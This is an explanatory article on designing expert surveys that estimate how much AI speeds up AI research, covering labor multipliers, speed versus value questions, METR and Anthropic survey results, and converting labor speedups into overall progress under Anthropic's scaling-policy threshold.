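# How to design expert surveys that measure how much AI speeds up AI research

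## Why experts are asked how much AI speeds up AI research

Companies that build AI systems now use AI to build the next ones. Their staff use it to write code and run experiments, and report that they get more done. How much more is hard to measure, so companies, evaluators and forecasters ask them to estimate how many times faster they work with AI, or how many times more they produce, than they would without it. *Elicitation* is a planned procedure for getting numerical judgments from people who know a subject. Here it is usually a short survey of technical staff.

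Published estimates of the speedup range from about 1.1 times to about 4 times, and informal ones go higher. Part of the spread exists because AI has improved. Much of the rest exists because the questions measure different things under the same name.

### What goes into AI research

*When AI builds itself*, by the Claude developer Anthropic, describes how AI contributes to its own development. It divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up infrastructure and oversee model training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose the next idea. A new training method typically starts as a hunch. Someone then has to code the method, test it on a small model and analyse the results before the company risks using it on a large one.

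AI helps with these steps unequally. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but a large gap remains in choosing goals. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code and 20 on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 22 hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

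People's work is also only one input to AI research. The others are computing power ("compute") for experiments and far more compute to train the final model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the three combine. Researchers use experiment compute to discover better algorithms and methods. Those methods, multiplied by training compute, determine how capable the model is. If researchers think twice as fast but have no more compute for experiments, the pace of discovery will not double.

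Economists measure how much an input matters by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by one percent. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experiment compute matter equally, so each has an elasticity of one half. Labor must then become four times as productive for methods to improve twice as fast, because the square root of four is two. So one researcher can say that AI makes the staff four times as productive, another that it makes methods improve twice as fast, and both can be right about the same laboratory.

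### What a multiplier compares

All these numbers are *multipliers*. A multiplier is how many times faster or more productive something is with AI than in a baseline, usually one with no AI or with older AI. A multiplier of 1x means no effect. Some surveys instead report a percentage gain, which is easy to misread. A gain of 50% is 1.5x, and a gain of 150% is 2.5x.

The speedup is hard to measure because the baseline is a *counterfactual*, a situation that would have existed if one thing had been different. Nobody can observe the same laboratory in the same month, with the same staff and chips, but without AI. The laboratory's own past is a poor substitute. In 2023 it had weaker AI, but it also had fewer people and less compute, and it had not yet used up the easier ideas.

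An experimenter can randomly choose which tasks people may use AI on, then compare how long tasks take with and without it. This measures the speedup on those tasks, but not across a whole company, where everyone uses everyone else's code and results. For a whole company, someone has to judge what would have happened without AI. Researchers are natural people to ask because they know what they did last month and can at least try to imagine doing it unaided.

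### Who uses the numbers

Forecasters use experts' estimates of the current speedup as a starting point. Many models of future AI progress contain a loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research brings better AI sooner. The loop starts from the current speedup, so two forecasters who agree about everything else will still predict different dates for very capable AI if one starts from 1.2x and the other from 2x. These predicted dates are called timelines. Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a figure that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It also calls for a third party to survey employees, managers and leadership, and for a standard method across companies.

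Forecasters can also easily get their starting points wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. That November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. Cotra then worked backwards from the faster pace to the gain in researchers' labor. If AI has doubled the pace at which capabilities advance, that gain must be much larger, perhaps about tenfold, though Cotra calls this very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12x. Here the self-reports served as a check on a forecaster's model instead of an input to it.

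Evaluators use surveys alongside other evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on its estimate and reviewed employee surveys, internal performance data, training compute and staffing records. Most of that material is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the few numbers that companies publish, several of which come from staff surveys.

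For the companies themselves, a multiplier can bear on a formal commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated research and development. The wording below comes from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still gave as the current version on December 2. Either of two developments would cross the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research. Anthropic considers that to have happened when both of these conditions hold:

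- The company observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The pace must be double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, such that a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

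Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of baseline progress into one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, a single year would bring two ninefold increases, or 81-fold in total.

Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In a note on the April revision of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean either one, and chose progress in capabilities. A one-line survey question can be ambiguous in the same way.

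The July revision also covered a case that the earlier version missed. Suppose AI makes progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but growth in staff and chips has slowed, so the actual pace is no faster than in earlier years. A researcher who answers "2x" is correct, but the threshold has not been crossed. A survey can help estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI and how much of the change AI caused, but comparing the current pace with earlier years requires other data.

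On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. In an amended securities filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but had called that judgment uncertain.

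The margin had been small since the summer. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's reviewers, who saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. Those figures came from company data, not a staff poll, but they show that a small error could change the decision.

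### The published figures

The best-known survey results look like this.

| Date | Respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 4 frontier AI researchers | about 1.15x |
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic staff | 50% gain (1.5x) |
| Early 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | 2.5x |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff | about 4x |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4x to 2x in value, 3x in speed |

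The speedup surely grew somewhat over the period the table covers. When METR asked the 349 technical workers in its survey the same question about different years, the median answer was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. But growth over time cannot explain why METR's respondents and Anthropic's gave such different answers in the same spring.

The surveys asked about different quantities. Anthropic asked how much more output its staff produced on projects they would have worked on anyway, while METR asked separately about the value and the speed of people's work. Both used work without any AI as the baseline, but Anthropic's staff judged Mythos Preview, while METR's respondents judged whatever AI tools they had around March 2026. Wording matters even when the same people are asked about the same quantity. METR asked about value in three ways,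 and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

The choice of respondents also matters. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of Anthropic staff say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Researchers must then summarize the answers in one figure. The 2.5x in the table is the mean of 16 answers that ranged from 1.3x to 8x, and the median was 2x.

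Anthropic expects that the true gain in March 2026 was somewhat lower than its own highest figure of 4x, though it finds the overall claim plausible.

### Why ask people at all

METR compares surveys with other ways to study how AI affects research. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models, are easy to repeat, but they tend to cover tasks that evaluators can score easily, and it is hard to convert a test score into a speedup. Anthropic says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Randomized experiments offer far better control but are very expensive, and METR expects their cost to rise because the more AI helps, the longer people take on the tasks they must do without it. Records of how people use AI in practice are plentiful, but it is often hard to tell cause from effect in them.

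A survey costs little and can reach hundreds of people across many kinds of work. Its main weakness is that people are bad at answering hypothetical questions about their own productivity. In METR's early 2025 experiment, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by an average of 40 percentage points. METR still recommends that AI companies run surveys, but with more careful questions than they have used so far.

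Companies can also survey the people who work every day with a model that nobody outside has tried. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported on a model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding and data generation and that the company did not plan to release. Outside testers cannot run public benchmarks or their own trials on such a model, and even METR's reviewers did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

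## Choosing which speedup to ask about

The question "How much more productive does AI make you?" has at least six reasonable readings, and each can have a different correct answer. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research described four of them while trying to work out what Anthropic meant by a fourfold productivity gain. METR focuses on two more, speed uplift and value uplift, which concern one person's work rather than a whole company's.

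| Quantity | A question that would elicit it |
|---|---|
| Serial labor multiplier | Suppose the company lost all AI assistance but everyone worked X times as fast. At what X would it be as productive as now? |
| Parallel labor multiplier | Suppose the company lost all AI assistance but had X times as many staff, with the same mix of skills and knowledge. At what X would it be as productive as now? |
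| Slowdown on current work | If the company redid last week's work without AI, how many times as long would it take? |
| Share of work done by AI | What percentage of last week's work did AI do? |
| Speed uplift | How many times as long would the tasks you did last week have taken you without AI? |
| Value uplift | How many times as valuable is your work as it would have been, in the same hours, without AI? |

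The significance of a published figure depends heavily on which of these speedups it measures. In April, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's serial labor multiplier was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. If Greenblatt had come to believe that the 4x figure was a serial multiplier, the median forecast for an AI that automates coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years. The figure would be much less significant if it meant only that employees would need four times as long to do their current tasks by hand.

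### Faster staff and more staff

A serial labor multiplier of 2x means that AI assistance is as useful to the company as having everyone work at double speed without AI. People would do everything faster, including meetings, thinking, and coding, without getting more tired. The parallel multiplier instead compares AI assistance to having more people working at normal speed.

Greenblatt considers ten times as many staff worth much less than staff who work ten times as fast. Someone who works ten times as fast can do ten colleagues' jobs one after another in the same time, but ten people cannot replace one fast person when each step depends on the result of the one before. If a project has ten such steps, each a day long, staff who are ten times as fast finish it in a day, while ten times as many staff still need ten days. Even if they could divide five of the steps perfectly among ten people,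 the project would take five and a half days, which is about 1.8 times as fast, before counting the time people spend explaining things to each other.

The same AI therefore has a higher parallel multiplier than serial multiplier. If AI is worth a doubling of everyone's speed, the company might need three or four times its staff to do as well without AI. A respondent who thinks in headcount would then answer 4x and one who thinks in speed would answer 2x, even though they agree about how much AI helps.

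Either way, respondents have to compare two companies, one with AI and one without, that would be doing different work. A commenter on the Redwood Research post noted that very fast people without AI would still write less code than ordinary people with it. Coding would still take them a long time relative to other tasks, so they would spend more of their time on those tasks. The commenter concluded that labor multipliers are imperfect, but less so than the slowdown on current work or the share of work done by AI, neither of which accounts for how AI changes what a company does. That seems right. Respondents can still judge at what speed the two companies would be equally useful, though they would be judging value as well as time.

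People also disagree about what counts as labor. The earlier post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defined the same quantity as the employee speedup that would be as useful to an AI company as its AI. A commenter objected that companies train reasoning models partly on data that other AIs generate or grade. Without AI to do this, the training method might not work at all, even if employees' brains ran at double speed. The commenter argued that, by this definition, a fairly weak model might already have more than doubled research labor. Greenblatt, who wrote the post, replied that the definition covers only work that employees might otherwise do, and admitted that this makes it less precise. A survey's instructions need the same restriction. Without it, one respondent will imagine a company whose staff lack coding assistants, while another will imagine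 a company that cannot train a modern model.

### Why 90% of the work is not 10x

"AI does 90% of our work" means a tenfold speedup only if the tenth that people still do used to take a tenth of their time, the AI's part now takes up nobody's time, and the staff would have done all of this work without AI.

Suppose AI writes 90% of the code for someone who used to spend half of a 40-hour week coding. If every line took equally long to write, that saves 18 hours. If the person then spends 6 hours instructing the AI and checking its code, the week's work takes 28 hours instead of 40, a speedup of about 1.4x. Greenblatt also notes that people may spend a long time understanding a problem well enough to hand it to an AI, and that it is unclear whether to count that time as part of the person's share of the work or the AI's.

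The share of code that AI writes also levels off when the speedup may be growing fastest. According to Kwa, Anthropic's staff merged 2.5 times as much code per person in the last quarter of 2025 as in the baseline years, and AI already wrote most of it. Two quarters later they merged eight times the baseline amount. Output per person had more than tripled, while AI's share could only rise from most of the code towards all of it.

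Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks employees to estimate, in bands of 20 percentage points, what percentage of their work "involved" Claude or other AI tools. The question is useful for tracking adoption, and people can probably answer it fairly well. But the answers can't be converted into a speedup multiplier, because work can involve an AI that contributed almost nothing to it.

### How a change of tasks inflates speed

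Asking about speed uplift has a drawback, because people choose different tasks once they have AI. It can seem like the safest thing to ask about because it concerns tasks the person has just done.

In the earlier example, someone spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on other work. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the same tasks take 4 + 20 = 24 hours, so the speedup is 40/24, or about 1.67x. But this person will still work a full week. If they again spend 20 hours on coding and 20 on other work, they produce five times as much code as before. Without AI, this new task list would take 100 + 20 = 120 hours, so the speedup is 120/40, or 3x. The AI and the person's skill are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the task list.

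A note by METR (2026) on task substitution works through a case with the same proportions and adds a measure of value. It assumes that value is the square root of the product of the two kinds of output, so doubling both doubles the value but doubling only one does not. Producing five times the code with the same amount of other work is then worth √5, or about 2.24, times as much. In this case, uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks, and METR expects the same order in general.

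*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the definitions in symbols. Let *t* be the hours each task takes without AI and *t′* the hours it takes with AI. Let *x* be how many of each task the person did before AI and *x′* how many they do now, and let *u* be the value of a whole set of tasks. Σ means the sum over all tasks.

- Uplift on old tasks = Σ*t x* / Σ*t′ x*
- Uplift on new tasks = Σ*t x′* / Σ*t′ x′*
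- Uplift in value = *u*(*x′*) / *u*(*x*)

Economists face this problem when they measure the cost of living. When some goods become cheaper, economists can calculate the savings on either what people used to buy or what they buy now. The first method understates how much shoppers gain because it ignores that they can switch to the cheaper goods, while the second overstates it because people wouldn't have bought so much of those goods at the old prices. With AI, the same reasoning applies to hours instead of money. METR traces the result to the economist Konüs in 1924.

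With AI, people could still do their old list of tasks and use the hours they save to do more of the same. If they choose a different mix, it should be worth at least as much to them, so value rises by at least the old-task figure. Someone without AI could match today's value without doing today's list, by skipping the tasks that are slow by hand and doing more of something else, so the new-task figure overstates the hours they would need.

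This order may not hold in practice. The argument assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. METR warns that the order could reverse if people misjudge where AI helps, or use it partly to learn it. Kwa adds that writing code with AI is often more fun than it used to be, which may lead people to do more of it than the research needs. The gain in value could then be smaller than even the old-task figure.

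The gap between speed and value is widest for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. In the report on its 2026 survey, METR imagines an academic who spends 10% of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the speed uplift is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, so the work done in a 40-hour week would have taken 156 hours without AI. The academic built the website with AI but had not built it before, which implies only that it is worth at least the 4 hours it took and less than the 120 hours it would have taken by hand. If it is worth 6 hours of their other work, the whole week is worth 42 ordinary hours, and the value uplift is 1.05x.

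METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill give an example: one of them began building personal apps with AI once a model could produce a working app in a single attempt. This cut months of work to minutes and felt like a huge gain in productivity. But earlier tools had already made such apps easier to build, and he still hadn't thought them worth the effort, so they count the gain in value as modest. Kwa describes similar habits among METR's staff, who have built a visualizer for the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If people used to do almost none of a task and now do a lot of it, speed uplift can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

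Asking about broad categories such as coding or writing, and weighting them by how people used to spend their time, does not help much. METR's note makes this point about a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory, who put the productivity gain from the Claude chatbot at roughly 17%. They combined the finding that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, with an estimate that it cuts the time for a task by 80%. The categories come from a list of jobs as they were before AI, which should make the estimate cautious. But the 80% comes from the requests people brought to Claude, and within a category such as "preparing memos", people bring the memos that Claude is good at. A survey respondent estimating how much AI speeds up "coding" will probably also think of the coding they give to AI.

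Better timekeeping does not solve the problem either. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using the coding agent Claude Code and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, but only on tasks staff had chosen to do with the agent. Even in a randomized experiment, people choose which tasks to bring. In an update on its developer experiments, METR (2026) reported that some participants attempted different kinds of tasks with AI agents, so differences in time may not reflect differences in value.

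One solution is to hold the task fixed. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to match the result reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8x. Participants could not inflate that figure by switching to easier work. But it covers only one task, compares one AI with another, and excludes any gains from choosing tasks well.

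### What METR asked and what people answered

METR designed its 2026 survey of technical workers to separate speed from value. One question concerned speed: how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. Three others concerned value, which METR defined broadly as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* prints the wording of all three. In substance they were:

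- Copies: how many new hires with your skills and knowledge, but no AI, would your team need to make up for losing you?
- Months: without AI, how many months would you have needed "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"?
- Fraction: if you lost your AI tools, "what fraction of the value you currently deliver" could you still produce?

The copies question measures a parallel labor multiplier for one person. The months question measures something close to a serial labor multiplier, because having two months for a month's work is much like working twice as fast. Value uplift is one divided by the answer to the fraction question, so someone who could still produce half the value has an uplift of 2x.

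The median was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. The theory of old and new baskets predicts that speed will be higher, and METR had expected this. METR was surprised that the gap was not larger, because it thought many people were using AI for things like the academic's website.

Of the three value questions, METR expected the copies question to produce the largest numbers, since several people have to coordinate and one person does not, but the answers to it were not clearly larger than those to the months question. METR also meant the months and fraction questions to be two forms of the same question, because someone who needs two months to match last month's work should be able to produce half of it in one. A Financial Times columnist who tried both estimated that last month's work would have taken perhaps an extra week without AI, and that about 80% of its value would survive the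 loss of AI, both of which imply 1.25x. Among METR's respondents, however, the two questions gave noticeably different results. According to the Financial Times, the fraction question produced the lowest estimate of the three, 1.6x on average.

Careless answers may explain some of this, but careful respondents can also give different answers to the two questions. Someone who loses AI will presumably do the most valuable work first. They might produce 70% of last month's value in one month and need a second month for the remaining 30%. The correct answers would then imply a speedup of 2x for the months question and about 1.4x for the fraction question. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the time-based and value-based definitions coincide when doubling every task doubles the total value. When extra work is worth less and less, the two can differ, and the months question gives the higher number.

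METR used the three questions partly to check whether each respondent's answers were consistent. The answers to the value questions correlated only moderately. METR had not expected perfect agreement because the questions differ slightly, and respondents may have noticed the check and adjusted their answers to match. Different people found different versions easiest to answer, but the results were broadly similar when METR used each person's answer to their preferred version. METR excluded only 3% of respondents for poor-quality answers. These results suggest that most people had a stable opinion, but METR says it has little means of testing whether those opinions were correct.

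METR did look closely at the seven most extreme respondents, who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had public results that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated their gain in value. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions did not fit its own sense of what AI agents can do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity. It had too little information to judge the last two. So asking about value does not stop people from answering about speed, and nobody in this group clearly had the gain in value that they reported.

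### Value or speed

METR argues for asking about value because it is closer to what survey designers usually want to know, which is how much more an employee contributes to AI research. It suspects that Anthropic's staff answer productivity questions by thinking of how long their present tasks would take without AI, and so overestimate their gain. Asking about speed can also underestimate the gain, since it may miss cases where AI lets people do more valuable work than they could before. Both errors come from the choice of tasks, and they grow as AI becomes better at some tasks than at others. In METR's first example, AI doubles the speed of half the work, and uplift is 1.33x on old tasks and 1.5x on new ones. With a fivefold speedup, the figures are 1.67x and 3x.

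The argument against asking about value is that people find it hard to judge. Someone can remember a task and estimate how long it would have taken, and an experimenter can check that estimate with a clock, but can't check an estimate of value this way. The Financial Times columnist who estimated an extra week of work thought that three days of it had been critical and that readers might not have missed the other two. Only the readers could say whether those two days added anything, and if they didn't, the answer falls from 1.25x to 1.15x.

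The newsletter's other writer goes further and doubts that individual productivity means much inside an organization, because the value of one person's work depends on what others do with it. She cites data from the software platform Faros on 22,000 developers. They produced more code with AI, but review and testing took longer, and incidents tripled compared with developers who used little AI. A programmer in such a company might report a large gain in value without seeing the extra work their code caused for reviewers. METR accepts that individual value is only a proxy, because it does not cover research that AI does on its own or changes in how a company organizes itself.

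METR also tried to measure value indirectly, by asking what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence of a substantial gain, because employers, not employees, receive most of the value of the extra work, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated wage.

On balance, it is still better to ask about value than speed, but the objections show that the question needs care. Answers about speed may be more precise, but they can reflect time saved on websites and dashboards that hardly matter to the research. The months question is the best of METR's three for this purpose because it expresses value as an amount of labor, which is what a labor multiplier measures. A designer could word it this way: "Think of everything you delivered last month. Without AI, and free to choose your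 tasks differently, how many months would you have needed to deliver work of equal value to your team?" The phrase "free to choose your tasks differently" is meant to stop people from simply estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI.

Designers should then ask, as a second question, how many months the same person would have needed to do exactly the same tasks without AI. This gives respondents a separate place for the large number they may have in mind, and it shows designers how far respondents' work has shifted towards tasks that AI made quicker. Designers can also use it to check the answers for consistency. Redoing the same tasks is one way of delivering equal value, so the answer about value should never be higher than the answer about speed. If it is, the respondent has misunderstood one of the questions. If the survey is meant to produce a figure for a whole company,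 designers should also ask the serial labor question of people who have an overview of the company's work.

This choice has drawbacks. Respondents need more time than for a single question about productivity, and many of METR's respondents already complained of fatigue. The answers will be noisier than answers about speed, and no experiment can check them directly. If extra work has diminishing returns, the months figure will exceed the actual gain in value. A company that has been asking about speed cannot continue its old series with the new question. It would have to ask both questions for at least one round to learn how much its own staff's answers to them differ.

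## Turning a labor speedup into a speedup of overall progress

Suppose a company's staff agree that AI is as useful to them as working four times as fast. Forecasts and safety policies usually require an estimate of how many times faster AI capabilities improve. That speedup is smaller because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training.

How much smaller the overall speedup is than the labor speedup depends on assumptions. Under assumptions researchers find plausible, a 4x labor speedup becomes an overall speedup of about 1.3x to 2.1x, so the choice of assumptions can determine whether a company reaches Anthropic's threshold of a doubling.

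### Amdahl's law

The simplest conversion comes from computer engineering. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the remaining parts allow. Let p be the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s the number of times faster it becomes. Then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If staff work for 11 days of a 20-day project and wait for experiments for the other 9, p is 0.55. If AI makes the staff four times as fast, the project takes 11/4 + 9 = 11.75 days, a speedup of 1.70x. At ten times as fast, the speedup is 1.98x. Even if the staff's work took no time, the experiments would still take 9 days, so the speedup cannot exceed 20/9, or 2.22x.

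This is one reason employees can honestly report large gains while their company speeds up much less. Once the staff's work takes under three days, nearly all the remaining time is waiting, and speeding up the staff further saves little time.

Amdahl's law assumes that the company follows the same steps as before, in the same order. Faster staff would change those steps. They could study each result more closely before launching the next experiment, try ideas on smaller models first, or start another project while an experiment runs. Amdahl's law tends to understate the gain because it leaves out these changes, which get more research out of the same chips.

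### Letting labor stand in for compute

Economists describe such trade-offs with a *production function*, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. The most common one is called Cobb-Douglas. Applied to AI research, it is:

S = L^a × C^(1−a)

- S is the software progress multiplier: how many times faster algorithms and methods improve with AI than without it.
- L is the serial labor multiplier.
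- C is how many times as much compute the company has for experiments as it would have without AI. AI assistants do not add chips, so C is normally 1.
- a is the elasticity of software progress to labor, a number between 0 and 1.

The two exponents sum to one, so if labor and compute both double, progress doubles too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research starts from this case, in which a company whose staff work X times as fast and have X times the compute should make progress X times as fast, apart from a small loss because more chips are not quite as good as faster ones. If compute is unchanged, the formula becomes S = L^a.

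Under Cobb-Douglas, faster staff always help. With a = 0.55, every doubling of labor multiplies the pace of software progress by about 1.46, however fast the staff already are. On the same chips, a hundredfold labor speedup makes progress 12.6 times faster, and a millionfold speedup makes it about 2,000 times faster. The last figure is hard to believe, because at some point even a perfect researcher has learned everything they can from the experiments the chips can run.

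A more general formula can represent such limits. Economists call it the CES function, for *constant elasticity of substitution*:

S = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

S, L and C mean the same as before. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, and ρ is a convenient way to write σ in the formula. Kwa, who uses the same function for coding and other research work, compares inputs with a low σ to left and right shoes and inputs with a high σ to butter and margarine. The number a is now the elasticity to labor before AI has sped anyone up.

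As σ approaches 1, the CES function turns into Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, labor replaces compute more easily, and the gains are larger. Below 1, the overall speedup has a ceiling, which equals (1 − a)^(1/ρ) when compute is fixed. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with a in place of p, and the ceiling is 2.22x, as in the 20-day project. At σ = 0, labor cannot replace compute at all, so faster staff bring no gain until the company buys more chips.

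The table gives the software progress multiplier for a = 0.55 and unchanged compute.

| σ | 4x labor | 10x labor | 100x labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.70x | 1.98x | 2.20x | 2.22x |
| 0.8 | 2.02x | 3.01x | 6.60x | 24.4x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.14x | 3.55x | 12.6x | none |
| 2 | 2.40x | 4.79x | 35.4x | none |

At 4x, the rows are fairly close together, but at 100x they differ by a factor of 16. The shape of the Cobb-Douglas curve is therefore accurate enough for converting a present-day survey figure, but not for forecasting what happens when AI does nearly all the research, because that forecast depends mostly on σ. Greenblatt believes AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a CES function with a tight bottleneck, but relies on the formula only for increases of less than about 30x.

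Under the CES function, it is also risky to use an elasticity estimated in a different situation. If σ is 0.5, labor's elasticity starts at 0.55 but drops to 0.23 once staff are four times as productive, because compute has become the scarce input. A company that estimates the elasticity from recent experience and applies it to the whole speedup since before AI will understate the gain. For the same reason, a university group with few chips should not use a figure estimated for a company with many.

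### From software progress to overall progress

Better methods are only part of what makes models more capable. If w is the share of progress that came from methods before AI sped them up, and the rest came from growth in training compute, then:

overall progress multiplier = w × S + (1 − w)

Methods improve while training runs grow, and the two contributions to overall progress add up. When training compute grows slowly, the overall speedup is therefore smaller than the software speedup, but it is not capped as it would be by the waiting time in Amdahl's law.

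Greenblatt sets the exponent a at 0.55 and the weight w at about two thirds. A 4x labor speedup then makes methods improve 4^0.55 = 2.14 times as fast, which he rounds to 2.15. Overall progress is 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76 times as fast, or about 1.75x. He also calls exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible", and they change the result a great deal. The table also includes the exponent of 0.5 that Cotra used in her simple model.

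| a | Software progress at 4x labor | Overall progress at 4x labor | Labor needed to double software progress | Labor needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52x | 1.34x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 2.00x | 1.67x | 4.0x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 | 2.14x | 1.76x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.64x | 2.09x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

The result also depends on w. In Anthropic's illustrative baseline year, training compute and algorithms each provide half of the progress. With w at one half, a 4x labor speedup gives a 1.57x overall speedup instead of 1.76x, and doubling the overall pace takes a 7.4x labor speedup instead of 5.3x.

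The last two columns are easy to mix up. "AI has doubled the pace of R&D" can mean that methods improve twice as fast, which takes about 3.5x labor on Greenblatt's central assumptions. It can also mean that capabilities improve twice as fast, which takes about 5.3x, because software must then improve 2.5 times as fast to make up for the third of progress that has not sped up. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress in capabilities, including progress from training compute, so the matching figure is 5.3x. Kwa, using Greenblatt's exponents, expects it to trigger at about 3.5x. Kwa also estimates that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers 2.83 times as productive. He converts this to a 1.77x speedup in R&D, which corresponds to only about 1.5x in overall progress. Anyone who publishes a converted figure should say which of the two speedups it measures.

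These formulas don't show whether progress is faster this year than last, because compute and the difficulty of finding new ideas also change. Kwa notes that if a company's compute triples in a year, its research input grows by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, even without help from AI. As the easy ideas run out, a company needs more and more research input to keep up the same pace.

The conversion also requires the right labor figure. Greenblatt's exponent applies to serial labor. Suppose AI is equivalent to doubling everyone's speed, but respondents think in headcount and answer 4x. The correct overall figure is then about 1.31x, but a designer who puts 4x into the formula will report 1.76x. Answers about speed uplift would inflate the result too. The months question gives a more suitable input, though it still concerns individuals rather than the company.

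### The 4x figure for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had to make this conversion publicly in April 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which assessed the model before the company gave it to a small number of partners. Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. The company's policy was concerned with a doubling caused by AI, so Anthropic had to assess whether AI had caused this acceleration.

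Anthropic thought not, for four reasons. People who had worked on the model attributed the gains Anthropic could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. The trend up to Mythos Preview could reflect help only from earlier models. Staff had reported several major research contributions by Mythos Preview itself early on, but on inspection these turned out to be smaller than they first thought, or different. The fourth reason was the survey and the conversion of its labor speedup into a speedup of overall progress.

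Anthropic reported asking technical staff how much "productivity uplift" Mythos Preview gave them compared with having no help from AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4x. (The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product. Using it keeps a few very high multipliers from dominating.) This is probably the same survey as Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 staff, in which the median was also about 4x. Anthropic took the answers seriously and found them consistent with its own experience.

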